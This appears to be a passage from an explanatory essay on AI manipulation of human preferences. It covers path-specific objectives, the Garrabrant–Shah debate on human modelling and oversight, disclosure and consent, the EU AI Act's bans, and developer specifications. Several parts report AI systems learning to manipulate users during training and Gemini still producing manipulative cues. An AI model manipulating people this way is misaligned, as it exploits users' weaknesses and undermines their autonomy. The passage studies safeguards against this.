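These figures come from recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. A real company would have to rely on the network's predictions, which can be wrong. When the researchers used those predictions to train a recommender without the penalty, the network estimated the recommender's combined score at 7.17, but the true score was 3.36. The network still ranked the penalised recommender well above this one, so its estimates were good enough to choose between the two but not to certify that either is safe.

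The method also penalises good changes. If someone discovers opera through the recommender, their new tastes differ from both their initial tastes and those that random suggestions would have produced.

### Removing the reason to change people

A path-specific objective leaves the system free to affect people's preferences but gives it nothing to gain by doing so. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start by marking part of the world as "delicate", which means that it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by interfering with it. Political beliefs are one of their examples. When the system evaluates an action, it calculates the reward as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under some default action:

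value of a = expected reward if the system does a, with preferences as they would be under the default

Suppose a news app can show either a balanced article or an angry one. The balanced article brings 4 clicks today and 5 tomorrow. The angry one brings 3 today, but it gives the reader a taste for anger that brings 10 tomorrow. An ordinary system picks the angry article because it brings 13 clicks in total and the balanced one brings 9. If the balanced article is the default, a path-specific system counts tomorrow's clicks as if the reader's tastes had developed under the default. The angry article's total is then 8 (3 + 5), so the system picks the balanced one.

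Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot fetching an ice cream. The long way round earns 1 because the ice cream melts. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. A path-specific robot calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it adapts to the new situation and takes the short way. (It has no reason to help them out of the water either. In the same way, a tutor or therapy app with this objective would have no incentive to improve the beliefs it was told to treat as delicate.)

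In a simulated recommender, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. It did not stop the drift, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their preferences, and accurate ones did so faster because they showed the same topics more often. Removing the incentive therefore makes a system safe only if accidental influence is mostly harmless. It would not help if the articles that interest someone most also radicalise them. A penalty for changing preferences would at least count against the recommender in that case, even if the change was accidental.

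The calculation also requires knowing how users' preferences would have developed under the default. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't show this for effects over more than one step without further assumptions, so the designer needs a good simulation of users.

Both methods protect people's preferences, but not their ability to choose well. Ticking plan B on the order form doesn't change a customer's preferences, so neither method would discourage it. If the angry article brought 5 clicks today because the reader already found anger hard to resist, the path-specific system would show it too (10 clicks against 9).

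### Should advanced AI avoid modelling people?

Penalizing an AI system for changing people's preferences requires a detailed human model, which a manipulator also needs. Another approach is to build AI systems that know as little about people as possible. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Rohin Shah of DeepMind debated this approach in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021).

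Garrabrant's argument depends on what researchers could detect by looking inside an AI system. If they found that a very capable system meant to do physics was reasoning about people, they would know that something was wrong. If the system's job involved people, they could conclude nothing from the same finding, because helping someone and manipulating them both require reasoning about that person. Garrabrant thought that 20 years of effort might make it possible to distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about humans, but saw no hope of distinguishing manipulation from legitimate modelling. Garrabrant also worried that the main proposals for making AI safe encourage it to reason about humans. Assistance games, for example, require the AI to learn about people.

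Shah agreed that modelling people is close to manipulating them, but argued that avoiding such modelling would mean giving up human oversight. If people judge a system's reasoning as well as its answers, the system will learn about its judges. Judging only the answers would teach it less about them, but could leave dangerous reasoning uncorrected. Shah also thought that what a system knows about people depends much more on its task than on who trains it, so people could train a physics system without teaching it much about themselves. Many useful tasks require modelling people, and Shah doubted that there is a realistic route to safe AI with very little of it.

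Garrabrant and Shah disagreed more about where research effort should go than about which systems to build. Garrabrant wanted more work on avoiding human models because so few people were doing it, while Shah preferred to improve oversight. Shah also favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

It is now largely too late to keep human models out of general-purpose assistants, because language models learn about people from the text they train on. Some now predict human choices better than specialised theories do. Leaving biases out of the human model wouldn't be enough to prevent manipulation, since the models that Williams and colleagues trained on user ratings learned to manipulate without being given a human model. Garrabrant's proposal remains practical for systems with narrow technical tasks.

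A designer can limit the information an assistant has about each person. Without background details, the model in Williams and colleagues' experiments would have been less able to identify vulnerable users, although people also reveal a lot in conversation. But an assistant without such details also couldn't use them to help people, for instance by remembering that someone is trying to stop gambling.

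### Disclosure, consent and easy refusal

Other safeguards restrict how a system may influence people. The easiest is to tell them about the influence. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) found that a default influenced people's choices even when they were told about it, despite a common worry that nudges stop working once people know about them. Participants filled in a hypothetical form stating what medical care they would want if they became too ill to decide, with one option already selected. The default influenced both those told about it beforehand and those told afterwards, who could then revise their answers.

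A designer with a helpful default can therefore disclose it and keep most of the benefit, but this also suggests that a notice gives little protection against a harmful default. Labels on AI-written arguments seem to have the same limitation. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed policy arguments to about 1,600 Americans. Nearly all of the participants who were told who wrote the arguments believed it, but labeling AI as the author didn't make the arguments significantly less persuasive. Neither study tested an assistant that had learned someone's weaknesses over months. Disclosure may still discourage companies from using methods they would be embarrassed to describe, and it lets journalists and regulators see which methods companies use.

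Making the default easier to refuse, by contrast, weakens a harmful default without hurting customers when the default is good for everyone. In the phone example, when B is ticked and only 20% of customers compare the plans and choose A, the average customer gets 6.8. If a clear side-by-side comparison raises that share to 60%, the average rises to 8.4. When A is ticked, every customer gets 10 with or without the comparison. Boosts have the same advantage, since a customer who has learned to read a price list can use that skill with any seller. But boosts take time and attention, and people kept the default in the first place to save both.

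Consent can make a stronger intervention acceptable. Someone who knows they have present bias might ask an assistant to hide food delivery apps after ten in the evening. The assistant then uses the bias, or at least works around it, for a goal the person has stated. Nofshin and colleagues set a similar condition for their exercise system.

An assistant that enforces limits people set for themselves faces a difficulty when they change their minds. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe someone with health problems who asks an assistant to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and order a burger. Obeying would defeat the purpose of the earlier request, but refusing would overrule an adult's choice about what to eat. The researchers' model cannot directly represent a wish about how one's own wishes should change, which is what the earlier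 request expressed. A practical compromise is a delay or reminder that the person agreed to in advance, with a way out that takes a little effort. But effort also makes harmful subscriptions hard to cancel, so the person should choose how much is required.

### What EU law prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2, 2025. The first ban covers systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". It applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and as a result causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

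A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", again where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities have been responsible for enforcing the bans since August 2025.

The first ban can apply even if a company didn't intend the distortion, because it covers techniques with that objective "or the effect". Under the Act's preamble, the company doesn't have to intend the harm either. This matters for systems that learn to manipulate people during training without anyone having planned it. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 describe manipulative techniques as typically exploiting cognitive biases or other weaknesses. They distinguish these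 techniques from lawful persuasion, which is open and respects people's autonomy.

The requirement of significant harm excludes many cases. Ticking plan B exploits a bias and makes the average customer worse off, but an overpriced phone plan would probably not count as significant harm. According to the preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising are also not in themselves harmful manipulation. The second ban doesn't help most customers, because present bias and inertia affect nearly everyone and aren't on the list of vulnerabilities. Ordinary consumer law may still apply to such cases. The bans are better suited to high-stakes cases, such as a chatbot that encourages a vulnerable user's dangerous plan. Even then, a regulator would have to show that the system changed the person's decision, which is hard to do from one person's conversations.

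### What developers promise

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, included a short list of red lines. One of them forbids using the models for "manipulation, for undermining human autonomy, or eroding participation in civic processes". In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, which it introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The red lines did not change, according to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

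One of the five values is human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is close to the aim of a boost. The new version also covers cases where what people ask for differs from what they would want on reflection. OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because this replaces the person's judgement with the model's. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as their decision.

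This rule answers the question that Carroll, Foote and colleagues left open. The model may predict the user's later view and tell them about it, but the user's present decision stands. The person who asked for a burger would presumably get a reminder of their earlier request and then the burger. The rule protects people from a paternalistic AI but lets them make predictable mistakes. Mowshowitz finds the new document similar in substance to the old one, and objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance for hard cases.

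Anthropic's comparable document for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), treats being non-manipulative as part of honesty. Claude should influence people through evidence and sound argument, not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, that is a sign that something has gone wrong.

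Anthropic's standard concerns the method, whereas the EU's bans also require significant harm. A message timed to exploit a customer's impatience to get them to save for retirement would pass the EU's test because it benefits the customer, but it would probably fail Anthropic's. A false claim of urgency about a cheap subscription might be legal under Article 5 and still break Anthropic's rule.

OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that their models don't always behave as described. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic writes in the online version of its constitution that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". Experiments by Akbulut and colleagues suggest that written rules have some effect. Gemini produced manipulative cues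 less often when it was told not to deceive than when it was told to manipulate, but it still produced some. A company can also change its rules at any time.

Developers' safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for before releasing a model, differ in how they treat manipulation. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category of risk in its Preparedness Framework, and said it would handle the problem through the Model Spec and restrictions on political use. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the framework's threshold if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. A shopping assistant whose manipulation costs each customer a few dollars a month would probably fall well below that threshold.
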